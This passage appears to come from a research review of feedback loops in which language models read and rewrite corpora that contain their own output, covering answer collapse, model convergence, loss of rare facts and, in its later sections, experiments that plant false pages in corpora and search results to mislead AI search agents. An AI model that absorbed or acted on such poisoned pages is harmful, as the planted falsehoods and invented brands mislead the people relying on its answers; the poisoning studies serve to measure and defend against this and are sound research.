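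GPT-5.2 Chat already gave matching answers to almost a third of advice questions before the Search loop began, so the loop accounts for 44 of the 75 points. For "best of" questions, nearly all of the collapse happened during the run. The control described earlier, in which no self-authored articles entered the corpus, rules out the prompt and the passing of rounds as causes.

The rates in the large GPT-5.2 experiments may be slightly inflated because, to save money, the experimenters stopped a run once its same-answer rate had been 100% for four rounds in a row. An advice question stopped this way counts as collapsed, even if its answers would have diverged again later.

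Gemini's answers collapsed least often and took longest to do so. On "best of" questions, they were collapsed in 44% of all rounds, compared with 64% for Claude and 67% for GPT-5.2 Chat. It is unclear whether Gemini is more resistant, because most of the margins of error overlapped when Druck and Smith compared the three models on the questions they had in common (41 "best of" and 45 advice questions). GPT-5.2 Chat had also started from different pages. Gemini was more likely than the other models to pick up items that only a few of its sources mentioned, which would slow the narrowing.

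Answers tended to collapse less on questions whose first answers were more varied. Across the Search runs on "best of" questions, collapse had a correlation of −0.34 with the number of different items in the first ten answers and −0.25 with the length of the answers. The first correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in collapse. Part of it probably follows from how collapse is defined, since ten answers that draw on forty names have more ways to differ than ten that draw on eight.

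### One article is enough to start it

The most surprising result is that Replace One had most of the effect of Replace All. In round two of Replace One, the model reads one self-authored article alongside all the remaining original pages, so the article is 10% to 20% of what it reads. The share of collapsed "best of" questions still rose from 3.0% to 22.8%, about three quarters of the increase under Replace All (3.0% to 28.7%), where every source was self-authored. For advice questions, the share rose from 21.1% to 50.9%, about 85% of the increase under Replace All (29.8% to 64.9%).

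One page in ten could not do this if each source had equal influence. Druck and Smith measured how often GPT-5.2 Chat cited each kind of source in that second round, on the "best of" questions. The citation rate was 7.4% for original pages written by people, 9.4% for originals that the detector GPTZero classed as AI-written, and 38.9% for the self-authored article.

AI authorship in general can't explain the gap. GPTZero classified about 40% of the original pages as AI-written, but only 3% of these questions had collapsed at the start.

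Better writing could explain it. GPT-5.2 scored every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored higher on most. They led by 1.23 points on answering the question directly, 0.78 on relevance, 0.74 on thoroughness and 0.65 on organisation. The two kinds of source tied on accuracy, and the original pages were slightly more specific.

Druck and Smith controlled for quality in two ways. They first kept only the sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, which left 75 self-authored articles and 118 originals. The citation rate was 38.2% for the self-authored articles and 13.3% for the originals. The originals in this group were cited more often than originals overall, so quality does increase citations, but the rate for self-authored articles hardly changed.

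They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. With all eight scores included, being self-authored added 26 percentage points to a source's citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29), while being an AI-written original added nothing. The raw gap between self-authored and human-written sources was 31.5 points, so the measured qualities explain only a small part of it.

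The answers also converge because models tend to overrepresent items from their sources. Druck and Smith found that items generally appeared in a larger share of answers than of sources, and that the effect levelled off once about five of ten sources mentioned the item. A moderately popular item can therefore become a regular part of the answers before the model's own articles are in the majority.

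### Is it self-preference?

Druck and Smith think the remaining 26 points are probably self-bias, which would fit earlier findings that language models favour their own text when they grade answers. They say they can't tell whether the model responds to its own style or to content that matches what it would have said anyway, and that an unmeasured feature could be responsible.

A good candidate for that feature is the article's overlap with the answer that the model is about to give. The experimenters made the article from an answer that the same model had just written to the same question, using nearly the same pages. Suppose the model is going to list eight streamers, and the article names all eight while three original pages each name four. If the model writes the list and then looks for support, it can cite the article for every entry, but each of the other pages for only half of them.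 The article would get the most citations even if a different company's model or a human editor had written it. The score for thoroughness captures some of this advantage, but it grades each source by itself and doesn't measure the overlap.

The comparison with AI-written originals doesn't settle the question either, because those pages came from unknown models, were written for unknown purposes, and didn't summarise the other sources in the prompt. The comparison does show that GPT-5.2 Chat doesn't strongly favour AI-written pages in general, as far as a detector can identify them.

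One way to test for self-preference is to replace GPT-5.2's own article with one that Claude wrote from the same pages. If the citation rate stays near 39%, the explanation is that the article is a convenient summary, but if it drops to around 10%, self-preference is the better explanation. Druck and Smith list this test as future work, along with adding a source that gives a different answer.

The citation analysis shows that a model's own article has far more weight than its share of the sources would suggest, and that general writing quality isn't the main reason. It doesn't show that the model recognises its own work or favours it because of who wrote it. The cause matters little for the loop inside a simulation, but it matters a lot for the web, where most AI-written pages that a chatbot finds will have been written by other models or in response to other questions. If the cause is self-preference,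 those pages should do less harm than the simulations suggest. If models give as much weight to any page that neatly summarises the other sources, those pages could do just as much harm, and so could a human-written round-up.

### Three models and one question about Bitcoin

Druck and Smith's simulations each use one model. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, three models share a store, so the experiment can show whether different models' answers become alike. Wang and colleagues used small models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama 3.1 from Meta, a DeepSeek chat model, and one from Mistral. The store began with twenty posts about cryptocurrencies, seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each round, every model read a random half of the store and wrote forty one-sentence answers to the same request about Bitcoin's future prospects. One answer from each model went into the store.

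To compare the models, Wang and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding with 768 numbers, averaged each model's forty embeddings, and measured the straight-line distance between the averages. They combined the distances into one number,

‖*D*‖ = √(Σ *D*ᵢⱼ²),

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*, and the sum counts every pair twice. Over sixty rounds this number fell from over 20 to about 5. If the three pairs were equally far apart, the distance within each pair went from about 8 to about 2.

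The sentences show the same change. In an early round, the Llama model's sentence predicted a stable price of around $30,000 while markets waited for the US central bank. The DeepSeek model's sentence was about adoption by PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla, and the Mistral model's was about regulation and new digital currencies. By round sixty, all three sentences mentioned mainstream adoption, institutions, a growing user base and regulation, and ended "while facing market volatility and security concerns". Each model's own forty answers had also become nearly the same.

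The synthetic share of the store after *t* rounds is 3*t*/(20 + 3*t*), which passes one half in round seven and reaches 90% in round sixty. The store is therefore a fairly extreme version of the web. But the models read at random, with no retriever favouring model text, so convergence evidently doesn't require a biased search tool.

Some of the drop in distance probably came from the models reading larger samples as the store grew. Each model drew its own random half of the store once per round and wrote all forty answers from it. At the start, half of the store was ten posts, so one model could easily get most of the optimistic ones while another got the pessimistic ones. By the end, half was about a hundred posts, and two random sets of that size are much more alike than two sets of ten. The models would have moved closer for this reason even if nothing they wrote had influenced what they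 wrote next. Keeping the number of posts fixed would have separated the two effects. The experiment also covers only one question, and the paper follows a single run of it.

Wang and colleagues take the convergence to mean that the network has used up the information in its original posts and settled into a stable state. They don't treat this as good or bad in itself.

### The proof with Gaussian mixtures

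To support the experiment, Wang and colleagues studied a simpler system in which they could prove convergence. They replaced each language model with a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of several bell curves. One can think of each curve as an opinion and its weight as how often the model produces it. All models share the same *B* fixed curves and differ only in their weights. The weight of curve *b* in model *i* is π_{i,b}.

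In every round, the models generate points and add them to a common store, and then each one reads *k* points drawn at random from it. For each point *u*, a model works out how likely it is that *u* came from each curve. Call this probability *o*ᵦ(*u*). The model then moves its weight a small step α toward it:

πᵢ,ᵦ ← (1 − α) πᵢ,ᵦ + α *o*ᵦ(*u*).

The full rule also has a small correction that fades as *k* grows.

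The proof takes four steps.

1. If the curves are far enough apart, each point clearly belongs to one of them. The average of *o*ᵦ over the store is then roughly the share of points that came from curve β, and this share is the same for every model that reads the store.
2. Subtract the update for model *j* from the update for model *i*. The shared term cancels and only the old difference remains, multiplied by (1 − α) for each point read.
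3. After *k* points, the expected difference is therefore about (1 − α)ᵏ times what it was. With α = 1/*k*, this factor is close to 1/*e*, or 0.37.
4. Over many rounds the factors multiply and the expected difference goes to zero.

Suppose one model gives the optimistic opinion a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. The expected gap of 0.6 falls to about 0.22 after one round, 0.08 after two and 0.03 after three.

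The published sketch then goes from the expected difference to the expected size of the difference without an argument. The two are not the same. If two people each toss a fair coin and score 1 for heads, the expected difference between their scores is zero, but their scores differ half of the time. The sketch would need to show that the random part of the difference also shrinks to zero. In this system it probably does, because *k* is half of a growing store, and the noise from drawing *k* points has a variance of roughly 1/*k*. With a fixed *k*, such as the eight records in the Baldrix experiment, two mixtures would keep differing by chance.

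Simulations of the mixtures are consistent with the claim. With two curves, the distance fell to nearly zero in all five runs of 200 rounds. With eleven curves, it fell less smoothly and dropped suddenly around round 160. Wang and colleagues infer from this that their language models might also have come closer in a longer run.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that the store starts empty, that the curves are fixed and well separated, and that the models skip a step that keeps the weights positive. The empty store probably matters least, since human posts would be the same for every model and would cancel in the second step. The fixed, shared curves matter more, because they mean that the models could all say the same things from the start and differed only in how often they said them. Real models also differ in what they know and how they phrase it, so Wang and colleagues expect the distance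 between language models to settle at a small positive number rather than zero.

The theorem is also limited to agreement between models. It doesn't account for answer collapse within a model, which the language models showed as well. Agreement doesn't imply collapse. For example, two mixtures that each give the optimistic opinion half of the time and the pessimistic one the other half are at distance zero, but each is still as varied as it could be.

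### Would a mix of models prevent it?

The three models in the Bitcoin experiment came from different companies and countries and still converged, so some variety among models is not enough to prevent this when they all read one store. The variety may have slowed convergence, but Wang and colleagues would have needed a second run with three copies of the same model to find out.

The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from retraining experiments. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Damian Hodel and Jevin West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text, about 0.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training on its share, each copy wrote continuations for a fixed set of passages. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally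 among the copies as the next training data, and repeated this for ten rounds. They used two models with about 125 million weights each, OPT-125m and GPT-2, and measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on.

A single model trained on all the text did best at first. Its average perplexity over the rounds so far stayed the lowest for three rounds with OPT-125m and two with GPT-2, but it then got worse quickly. Over the full ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The group of sixteen started badly because each member had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over time. With a larger version of OPT (350 million weights), the group of sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most, but the best number of models stayed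 much the same.

When the text is split among a larger group, each model also trains on less generated text per round, and Hodel and West accept that this accounts for part of the benefit. In a cleaner comparison that kept the amount of text per model the same, pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 gave lower perplexity than pairing either one with a copy of itself. Differences between the models helped, but adding identical copies didn't prevent the decline. Hodel and West also expect that a varied group can still degenerate eventually if it trains only on its own output.

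The benefit may not carry over to a shared corpus. In retraining, every model loses knowledge, and another model's output can restore some of it. In a retrieval loop, each model keeps what it knew at the start, and the documents lose information instead. A different model could add new material to those documents, or it could just summarise what is there, as the three Bitcoin models increasingly did. Also, perplexity on Wikipedia text measures how well models predict real writing, not how much their answers differ.

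Whether a mix of models would protect a shared corpus probably depends on what caused the 39% citation rate, which is still unsettled. If models give extra weight to their own writing, a corpus with many authors should collapse more slowly, because each model would read mostly other models' pages. If they give extra weight to any page that summarizes others, adding a second or third company's model would only produce more such pages.

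## Do rare facts disappear?

As answers to a question narrow, some items stop appearing in them, as Ninja did in Druck and Smith's Twitch example. Facts that few documents mention are most at risk. Whether later readers can still find such a fact depends largely on whether the loop ever removes documents. The mathematics is well understood, but very few experiments have followed particular rare facts through a reading loop.

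### The chance of missing a claim

Suppose a share *p* of the documents contains a claim, and a model reads *k* documents drawn at random. Each draw misses the claim with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them miss it is about

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 10, the chance that the model misses the claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The model would have to read 59 documents to bring that chance below 5%. The formula assumes a corpus so large that removing one document doesn't change the share that contain the claim. If five documents in a corpus of exactly 100 contain it, the chance of missing it in ten documents is 58%.

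If one reader misses the claim, little harm is done, because the next reader draws again from the same documents. The chance that ten readers in a row miss it is below 1%. Misses become harmful when the answers written from those draws replace the documents.

Retrievers don't usually draw documents at random, and a search for a rare claim will often find it. What matters is therefore the claim's share of the documents that could come up for a given question. Details that nobody asks about directly are most at risk. If everyone asks when the lighthouse opened, the model-written pages will give the year, and the name of its first keeper will stay on one old page that ranks lower each round.

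### Copying with and without deletion

The simplest model of the loop is neutral copying, in which each new document repeats the claim of a randomly chosen existing one. Suppose a corpus has ten documents, one of which holds a rare claim. In a replacement design, each round replaces all ten with new documents. The chance that none of the new documents copies the rare claim in the first round is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Copying alone can't restore a lost claim, and the chance that it is gone rises to 51% by the end of the second round.

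Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the general result for models that learn word frequencies from a corpus and write new text from them. If *M* newly generated words replace a fraction α of the corpus, and μₜ is the share of some rare group of words in round *t*, then

E[μₜ₊₁] = μₜ and Var(μₜ₊₁) = α²μₜ(1 − μₜ)/*M*.

The first equation means that copying has no bias against rare words, since their share stays the same on average. The second means that chance still moves the share up and down, especially when the new batch is small. With full replacement (α = 1), a share that reaches zero stays there. Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift and use it to explain how rare gene variants vanish from small populations. In the corpus of ten, every document eventually contains the same claim. It is the rare claim in 10% of runs, and in the other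 90% the rare claim disappears.

An append-only store follows different mathematics, known as a Pólya urn. You draw a ball from an urn, put it back along with another of the same colour, and repeat. Starting from the same ten documents, the chance that none of the first *t* copies repeats the rare claim is

9/10 × 10/11 × … × (8 + *t*)/(9 + *t*) = 9/(9 + *t*).

Suppose a store starts with ten documents, one of which contains the rare claim, and each new document copies an existing one at random. The chance that the rare claim has never been copied is 47% after ten copies and 9% after ninety. In those 9% of runs, the original document is still in the store, but it is now one of a hundred, so a model that reads ten at random will miss it 90% of the time. Averaged across runs, the rare claim's share stays at 10% throughout. Within each run, the share eventually settles at its own level, because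 each new document changes it less than the one before. The rare claim ends with under 5% of the store in 37% of runs and with over 30% in about 4%.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the drift prediction by retraining. Le fitted a simple model, which chooses each word based mainly on the previous two, to 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The model wrote a text of the same length, the next model trained on that text, and so on for twelve generations. The drift calculation, which used only the word counts, predicted that 20% of the rare words would remain, and 20% did. For *Moby-Dick*, both figures were 18%. When each generation also trained on all the earlier texts, there was no overall loss of rare words.

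After ten generations of training on its own output, the language model OPT-125m retained 59% of the rare words, compared with the 33% that drift predicted. Each generation had started again from the original pretrained weights, and Le suggests that these acted as a reserve outside the chain of copies. In a reading loop the weights never change, so a similar reserve should always be available. It may be least reliable for rare facts, where it would help most. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of what models can recall from their weights, found that rare facts were stored at nearly the rate of popular ones but were harder to recall. The reserve also doesn't include facts that appeared after training.

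Selection can also remove rare material much faster than chance. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's passages that the model rated most likely, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A filter that admits only typical-looking text to a shared corpus could have a similar effect.

### Deleted, unretrieved or unmentioned

A fact can be missing from an answer for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

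| State | Where the fact is | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | In no document | A fresh source, or the model's own memory |
| Unretrieved | In the corpus, but not in the documents the model reads | Another query, a different retriever or a longer reading list |
| Unmentioned | In the documents the model reads, but not in its answer | Another attempt, or a prompt that asks for more detail |

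Memory stores that AI agents keep for themselves do lose facts through deletion. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes how Mem0, one such memory system, overwrites old records when updating them. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews the five nearest stored facts whenever a new statement arrives, and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. The model deleted facts about people or things that the new statement wasn't about. For 13% of the facts, no version appeared anywhere in the results the store returned.

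Rewriting can make a fact harder to find without deleting it. In *Memory Tax* (2026), some memory systems still held the evidence for an answer but returned it later than a search of the raw conversation would have. They had split it into fragments, buried it in other content or changed the wording so it no longer matched the query well. Many reading loops also rewrite answers before storing them, so a rare detail could survive in a model-written page and still be hard to find.

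Omitting a fact can mislead a reader even if every remaining statement is true. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), which studies group decisions by AI agents, gives the example of a supplier that passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections contains no error, but it could change the decision.

An accuracy score can't distinguish a fact that has disappeared from one that agents can still recover but sometimes miss. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues tested agents on contaminated stores that had never lost a record. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 38 percentage points higher than the chance of a correct answer in one. Some gap was expected, since eight attempts can't do worse than one, but a gap this large shows that agents could often still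 find the correct answer when a single attempt missed it.

### Which items drop out of "best of" lists

Druck and Smith checked which items from the first ten answers remained at the end of a simulation. Items that few of those answers mentioned disappeared very often, and even items that all ten mentioned disappeared about 7% to 10% of the time. Items near the top of an answer survived more often, but they also tended to be the ones that most answers mentioned.

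Under neutral copying, the baseline for these figures, an item's long-run chance of vanishing should be one minus its initial share. That is 90% for an item in one of ten answers, 50% for an item in five and zero for an item in all ten. Chance alone can therefore explain why rare items usually vanish, but it explains less well what happened to the items that every answer mentioned.

Part of that loss may come from the small number of answers. An item with a 90% chance of appearing in any one answer will appear in all ten about 35% of the time, so some items that appeared in all ten were not certain to appear. But this can't easily explain why *Half-Life* had disappeared by round ten of a Replace All run on the best video games of all time. All ten first answers included it, so all the articles that the model read in round two should have included it too.

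A limit on the length of the answers could have this effect. If the articles together name fifteen games and the model writes a list of ten, it has to leave out five, even if some of them appear in every article. This would also be consistent with items near the top surviving better. Neutral copying doesn't include this competition for space, so it probably understates the risk for items in the middle and lower parts of a list.

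Questions with more varied first answers collapsed somewhat less, even though they had more rare items to lose. The dropout figures don't show whether a missing item was deleted, not retrieved, or retrieved but not mentioned. After Replace All or Replace One, the item may be gone from the corpus entirely, whereas Search keeps the original pages.

These items are also a poor stand-in for rare facts because they are entries in "best of" lists, and a list without *Half-Life* isn't wrong. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, so their analysis can't show what happens to a date or measurement that appears on only one page.

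### When people can pay for the full picture

Unlike the simulations discussed so far, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates people who can notice that something is missing and look for it if they think it is worthwhile. The simulation uses no language model. *AI & Society* published the paper in January 2025.

Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. (The curve is Student's *t*-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than a normal curve.) The simulation has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. In each round:

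1. Each person pays for a sample from the full curve, pays less for an AI sample, or does neither. AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean.
2. The 100 most recent samples, smoothed into a curve, become the new public knowledge.
3. People earn more the further their sample moves public knowledge towards the truth. If everyone neglects the tails, a sample from the tails becomes more valuable.
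4. People adjust their estimates of what each source is worth, at a learning rate of 0.05.

Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, takes the current public knowledge for the whole truth and samples from a correspondingly narrower curve.

Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth as a Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. For comparison, cutting the true curve off at 0.75 standard deviations and rescaling the rest gives a distance of about 0.5. Peterson says the two discounts put public knowledge 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth. The rounded distances give ratios of about 2.4 and 4.4, so only the first figure roughly matches.

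The loss was smaller when people updated their estimates faster, because they noticed sooner that samples from the full curve had become more valuable. It was also smaller when the discount was smaller or AI output covered more of the curve. Without generational turnover, public knowledge lost at most what lay outside the AI's range and then stayed stable. Changing the interval between new generations from three rounds to twenty made little difference.

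The generational rule has the same effect here as replacing documents in a corpus. New people can't return to the wider curve their predecessors knew, so each loss becomes the starting point for the next. In an append-only corpus, they could at least in principle go back to the old documents. Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse covers both cases, because it includes information that is still in an archive but that nobody thinks is worth looking up.

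By default, the AI in this model leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. That is more than 40% of the true distribution, including much that isn't rare. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, which leaves out only about 5%, the effect was minimal. The main results therefore describe an AI that gives only the most obvious views, and how closely real models resemble it is an empirical question.

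The payment rule is more optimistic. People in the simulation earn money whenever they move public knowledge towards the truth, which assumes that someone can always recognise a useful contribution. In practice, a local historian who finds the name of the first lighthouse keeper may earn nothing for it. A later economic model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, has a different incentive problem. In that model, people who work on their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows, so AI advice that replaces their effort also removes that contribution.

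### Few experiments follow a named fact

Apart from Druck and Smith's analysis of lists, hardly any published closed-loop reading experiments seem to follow named rare items from round to round. Wang and colleagues' Bitcoin experiment instead tracks the distance between models' answers, which can shrink whether or not a particular fact survives. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated people repeatedly consulted a model with access to all their opinions. On one topic, two opposed groups of opinions had merged into a narrow cluster after 200 rounds. The scoring places each opinion on a line between two extremes, so it can't show which arguments the simulated people stopped making.

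*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) comes closer to tracking content by passing a text through a chain of translations. It finds that distortions build up, although lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduce them. Each model in the chain sees only the previous version, so a lost detail can't be recovered from another document, whereas a shared corpus may hold several copies of it.

For discussions between agents, *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026) splits the original information into units and scores from 0 to 1 how well each agent's closest statement preserves each unit. The average shows how much of the original is still in circulation. Researchers could apply the same score separately to the answers in a reading loop, the retrieved documents and the whole corpus.

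The best evidence on named facts comes from another of Le's retraining experiments. Le invented 2,000 people and gave each a home in one of 50 cities. The human-written part of the data mentioned some people far more often than others. In a full training set, 200 appeared hundreds of times, 800 a few times and 1,000 about once. Each generation of OPT-125m started from the original weights and trained on a mix of true statements and the previous model's output. The facts did not change in this version of the experiment.

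When 10% of the statements in the mix were true, the models in generations six to ten named the right city for 11% of the people, compared with 55% when all the statements were true. Accuracy for the 200 most-mentioned people barely declined. A model that was right about those 200 and guessed the rest would score about 12%, so the models had probably lost nearly all their information about the other 1,800.

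For a reading-loop version, experimenters would need to place each invented fact in one, three or ten documents and ask about only some of the facts. They could then check the corpus, the retrieved documents and the answers in every round. In an append-only store, the arithmetic predicts that every fact would still be in the corpus at the end, and that the facts nobody asked about would be the hardest to retrieve.

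## What happens when false documents are planted in the corpus?

In the loops described so far, errors came from the original documents or from the models' own mistakes. Some experimenters plant false documents themselves, so they know what is false and can trace the falsehoods into the answers. In the two main experiments of this kind, planted documents did a lot of damage when they all supported the same wrong answer, and very little when they shared no false answer.

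### Five documents for one wrong answer

Chen and colleagues ran a second version of the *Spiral of Silence* loop with planted documents. For each question, GPT-3.5-Turbo made up five wrong answers, and the experimenters picked one at random. Each of the five models then wrote a short document supporting it. These documents replaced the ones the models had written from memory in the main experiment. The loop then ran for ten rounds as before, with no further instruction to write anything false.

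The table gives the planted documents' share of the top five results at the start.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | WebQ | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 27% | 18% | 25% | 47% |
| BGE-Base | 51% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
| Contriever | 61% | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| LLM-Embedder | 66% | 70% | 73% | 74% |

BM25 returned the fewest planted documents, and the answers written from its results also repeated the falsehood least often.

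On Natural Questions and PopQA, answers that gave the planted falsehood eventually outnumbered correct ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged that the planted documents also supported the chosen wrong answer more often on these two question sets (59% and 64%, respectively) than on the other two (48% each). Up to 16% of the planted documents supported the correct answer, despite instructions to support the wrong one. The models that wrote them may have been worse at arguing for a falsehood when they could answer the question correctly.

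Over the ten rounds, correct answers became slightly more common and wrong ones slightly less so. Chen and colleagues suggest that the correction came from the models' stored knowledge or from correct human documents retrieved early on. Most of the damage was therefore present from the first round, and the falsehood persisted through the loop without getting stronger.

### Twenty articles with no common error

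Yu and colleagues planted far more text but saw far less harm. In the adversarial scenario of their staged experiment, GPT-5-nano drafted an article for each question without seeing the web pages, then rewrote it with plausible but wrong names and numbers. These articles entered the pool on the same schedule as the content-farm ones, up to twenty per question. The judge still found 38% of them correct, compared with 52% of the real web pages.

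| Round | Planted share of pool | Planted share of top ten, BM25 | Planted share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 14.0% | 0.02% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 24.3% | 0.01% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| 20 | 67% | 19.0% | 0.09% | 65.6% | 67.9% |

BM25 ranked the planted articles well below the web pages, whereas a random draw in the last round would have returned 67% planted text. This is probably because the planted articles, unlike the content-farm articles in the other scenario, didn't reuse distinctive words from the web pages.

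The GPT-5-nano ranker kept almost all the planted articles out of its top ten, including the correct ones. It filled the list with nearly all ten web pages, whether they were right or wrong. It probably excluded the false articles for some reason other than their being false, such as the clickbait style of the drafts.

Even when BM25 passed planted articles to the answering model, they made up at most 0.5% of its citations. Yu and colleagues blame the pollution for the fall in accuracy from 68% to 66%, but the evidence is weak. With the GPT-5-nano ranker, hardly any planted articles reached the answering model, yet accuracy still dropped by nearly two points before recovering, so swings of this size evidently happen without them.

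### Why the two experiments disagree

The planted documents in *Spiral of Silence* were written to support the same wrong answer, so a model could find it in three of its five sources. Yu and colleagues' articles did not share a false answer, so a wrong claim in one had little support from the others. The models in *Spiral of Silence*, GPT-3.5-Turbo and four with 6 to 14 billion weights, were also about two years older than GPT-5-nano.

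A third difference is that *Spiral of Silence* was a closed loop, while Yu and colleagues added their articles on a schedule. This probably matters least, because the wrong answers in *Spiral of Silence* were already common in round one and declined slightly afterwards.

Neither experiment separates the effect of agreement among the planted documents from the effect of the models' age. Several tests from 2026 help by giving newer models a targeted falsehood. Some run on a closed collection of pages, and others put the false pages among real search results. The models' answers never become sources for later questions, so these tests measure a single pass of reading and answering.

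### One false page can be enough

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They kept only questions that GPT-5 couldn't reliably answer without searching. The true answer to each question was spread over several articles. In the adversarial condition, one false article appeared at the top of the agent's first search results. The agent could search again and read any number of articles.

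*DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks that resemble office research. One task is to identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, but no single document names it as the answer. The experimenters then add one short trade review that names a different supplier.

| Test | Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it |
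|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

People using the same search tool as Shah and Ozgur's agents answered 98% of the questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The questions were therefore still answerable with the false article present, although the sample was small and came from one world.

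Model age alone doesn't explain why Yu and colleagues saw so little harm. But these drops are probably close to a worst case. The facts were invented, so the models had no stored knowledge of them, and they had to piece together the true answer while the false page stated one directly. GPT-5.4 also lost 48 points instead of 66 when it ran in a different research agent.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer reports on 100 research tasks. One misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Some of the false conclusions were about a method, event or result that doesn't exist, and the web seldom has a page saying that something doesn't exist.

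### Why the rates vary so much

Other tests found much lower rates. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted product and service claims in search results on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The 13 models tested recommended the planted product or service in between 0.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) of their answers.

Luo and Chen (2026) found nearly the opposite order in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. They saved real search results for 225 products, changed the leading brand in the top three pages to an invented one, and asked 12 models for recommendations. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand least often, in 13.3% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49.8%. The highest rate was 73.8%.

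The two tests use different questions and different main languages, and only Chen, Ren and colleagues let the model search again. A model's score on one test is evidently a poor predictor of its score on the other.

False documents seem to influence a model more when it knows less about the topic. In Luo and Chen's test, an invented brand appeared in 23% of answers about phones and computers but 82% of answers about restaurants, where models know fewer of the real names. This suggests that local or obscure topics are the easiest to corrupt.

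Chen, Ren and colleagues found that models recommended the planted product more often when more different sources supported it, but that repeating one source had no effect. This fits the contrast between *Spiral of Silence* and Yu and colleagues' scenario. The effect also makes a shared corpus vulnerable, because several models' rewrites of one claim can look like different sources.

Studies differ on whether a planted document's search rank matters. Luo and Chen found that a single altered page got the invented brand into 27% of answers from the two most susceptible models when it ranked first, but only 1% to 4% at any lower rank. Zhu, Li and colleagues found adoption rates of about 65% whether the misleading documents came first, last or in between, and Chen, Ren and colleagues also found that rank had little effect. Luo and Chen's models answered from one fixed list, whereas the agents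 in the other two studies could run several searches, which may make the order of any one list less important.

### Agents can check, but seldom do

Zhu, Li and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it false. Three of those models also powered the research agents that later adopted the false conclusions. The models could recognise these documents as misleading when asked to check them, but often failed to do so during a longer task.

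The search records in the other tests are consistent with this. In Shah and Ozgur's worlds, GPT-5 averaged 6.5 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.6 with it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. In *DRNOISE*, agents that adopted the false answer had searched less and seen fewer of the records, though some had retrieved the evidence against it.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether agents check claims, in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They added 770 pages about invented brands to 72,039 real ones and gave ten agents 120 shopping questions. They presented the same false claims in three ways: as a bare assertion, in an ordinary-looking guide or review, and on a page with apparent supporting evidence. The rates below count only runs in which the agent came across the invented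 brand.

| Agent | Prompt | Bare assertion | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cautious | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cautious | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Cautious | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

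Across all ten agents, the cautious prompt raised the share of runs with an independent check from about 2% to 17%. A check counted as independent only if the agent searched for evidence about the brand and opened a new page from outside the planted set.

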